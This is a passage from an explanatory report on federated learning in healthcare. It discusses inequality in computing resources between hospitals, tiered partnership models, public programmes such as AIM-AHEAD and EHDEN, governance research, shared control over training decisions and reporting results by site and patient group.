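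Peltonen and Chomutare conclude that most of the budget for such a project has to go to coordination, governance and helping different professions understand each other. They give no figures, so these costs are hard to compare with the cost of hardware. They count the collaboration itself as the main achievement and do not report any effect on patients.

They also warn that federated learning may increase inequality, because some sites can have a single graphics processor while others have large clusters. They propose three tiers of membership. Full partners take part in everything, contributing partners take on selected tasks with support, and specialist partners provide something specific, such as a dataset. A poorly equipped hospital could then join by providing data. But if full partners alone chose the task and set the weights, the hospital's patients would gain little influence.

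According to Peltonen and Chomutare, the European Health Data & Evidence Network has harmonised more than 210 data sources in 30 countries. They attribute this to training, regular meetings and a shared data model. Converting records to a common format removes one of the tasks that can keep a small hospital out of federated learning, although the model still has to be trained.

### What public programmes have delivered

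The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funds AIM-AHEAD, a programme that supports AI in health research. *AI in Biomedicine* describes the programme's aims as building more inclusive datasets and a more diverse workforce, partly through historically Black colleges, Hispanic-serving institutions and tribal colleges. NIH's *AIM-AHEAD Coordinating Center* (2024) lists an award of $45.1 million for fiscal year 2024, within a project running from September 2021 to July 2026.

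The annual meeting in July 2025 had 463 participants, according to AIM-AHEAD's *Advancing Together*. For 2025–2026, AIM-AHEAD selected 130 trainees from 1,346 applications for four eight-month courses. That is about ten applications for every place, so demand for training appears to far exceed the programme's capacity.

These figures measure activity and don't show whether a poorly equipped hospital became able to train a model, or whether any model improved for an underrepresented group. The programme's aims are also much broader than federated learning. AIM-AHEAD's *2026 ReCARDO Research Award Program Now Accepting Letters of Interest* gives September 2026 as the earliest start for a new set of research projects, so it is too soon to judge them.

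Other efforts are at an earlier stage. The University of Queensland's *New research reveals critical governance gaps in healthcare's AI revolution* (2025) reports that researchers on Australia's National Infrastructure for Federated Learning in Digital Health project reviewed 39 studies. They concluded that the field lacked comprehensive governance frameworks, and drew one up. The Global Health Network's *data sovereignty* announces a task force on federated analysis, but says that a global effort is still needed to identify missing technologies and resources.

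Most proposals for direct investment in hospitals have not been carried out. *Perspectives on healthcare artificial intelligence policy from health equity professionals* suggests a national coalition in the United States that could charge companies for access to its resources. The coalition could then press state and federal governments to pay for better technology in under-resourced facilities.

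### Shared control and public results

Shared control means giving hospitals and communities a say in decisions that engineers often make before training starts, such as the disease, the size of the model, the reporting deadline, the weight given to each hospital's updates and the test set. Hospital C would have 5% of the votes if they were allocated by number of images and a third if each hospital had one vote, but its patients would have no vote under either rule.

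*Community-engaged artificial intelligence* describes one of the more concrete plans, an AIM-AHEAD grant for work with Alaska Native communities and Tribal health organisations. The project was in its third year, and the aims for its second stage were to share power more widely, build technical skills among community partners, address Tribal control over data, and consult patients as well as healthcare providers. Because these are only aims, they don't yet show what shared control achieves.

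Most research on governance concentrates on privacy rather than unequal compute. Mir and colleagues reviewed 38 studies, of which 16 discussed governance. Twelve of these covered privacy protocols. Nine called for collaboration between groups such as clinicians, ethicists and patient representatives, but few explained how to organise it. *Ethics In Federated Learning* (Jones and Barbereau, 2026) found a similar emphasis on privacy in 27 papers and seven interviews with practitioners.

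Reporting results by site and group is a more modest measure, which *Multimodal medical diagnosis* recommends for future federations. Each hospital would run the finished model on its own test patients and count the cases the model detected in each group. In the example with equal accuracy at every hospital, these counts would show the gap between the groups.

Small counts can make patients identifiable, and they vary a lot by chance. Adding up the counts from all hospitals reduces both problems but hides differences between hospitals. A federation could instead combine several years of results for each hospital, but it would then notice new problems later.

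This kind of reporting requires labels and staff time but much less computing power than training. A hospital whose computer is too weak to train the model may still be able to run it and report how well it works for patients whose data weren't used to train it.
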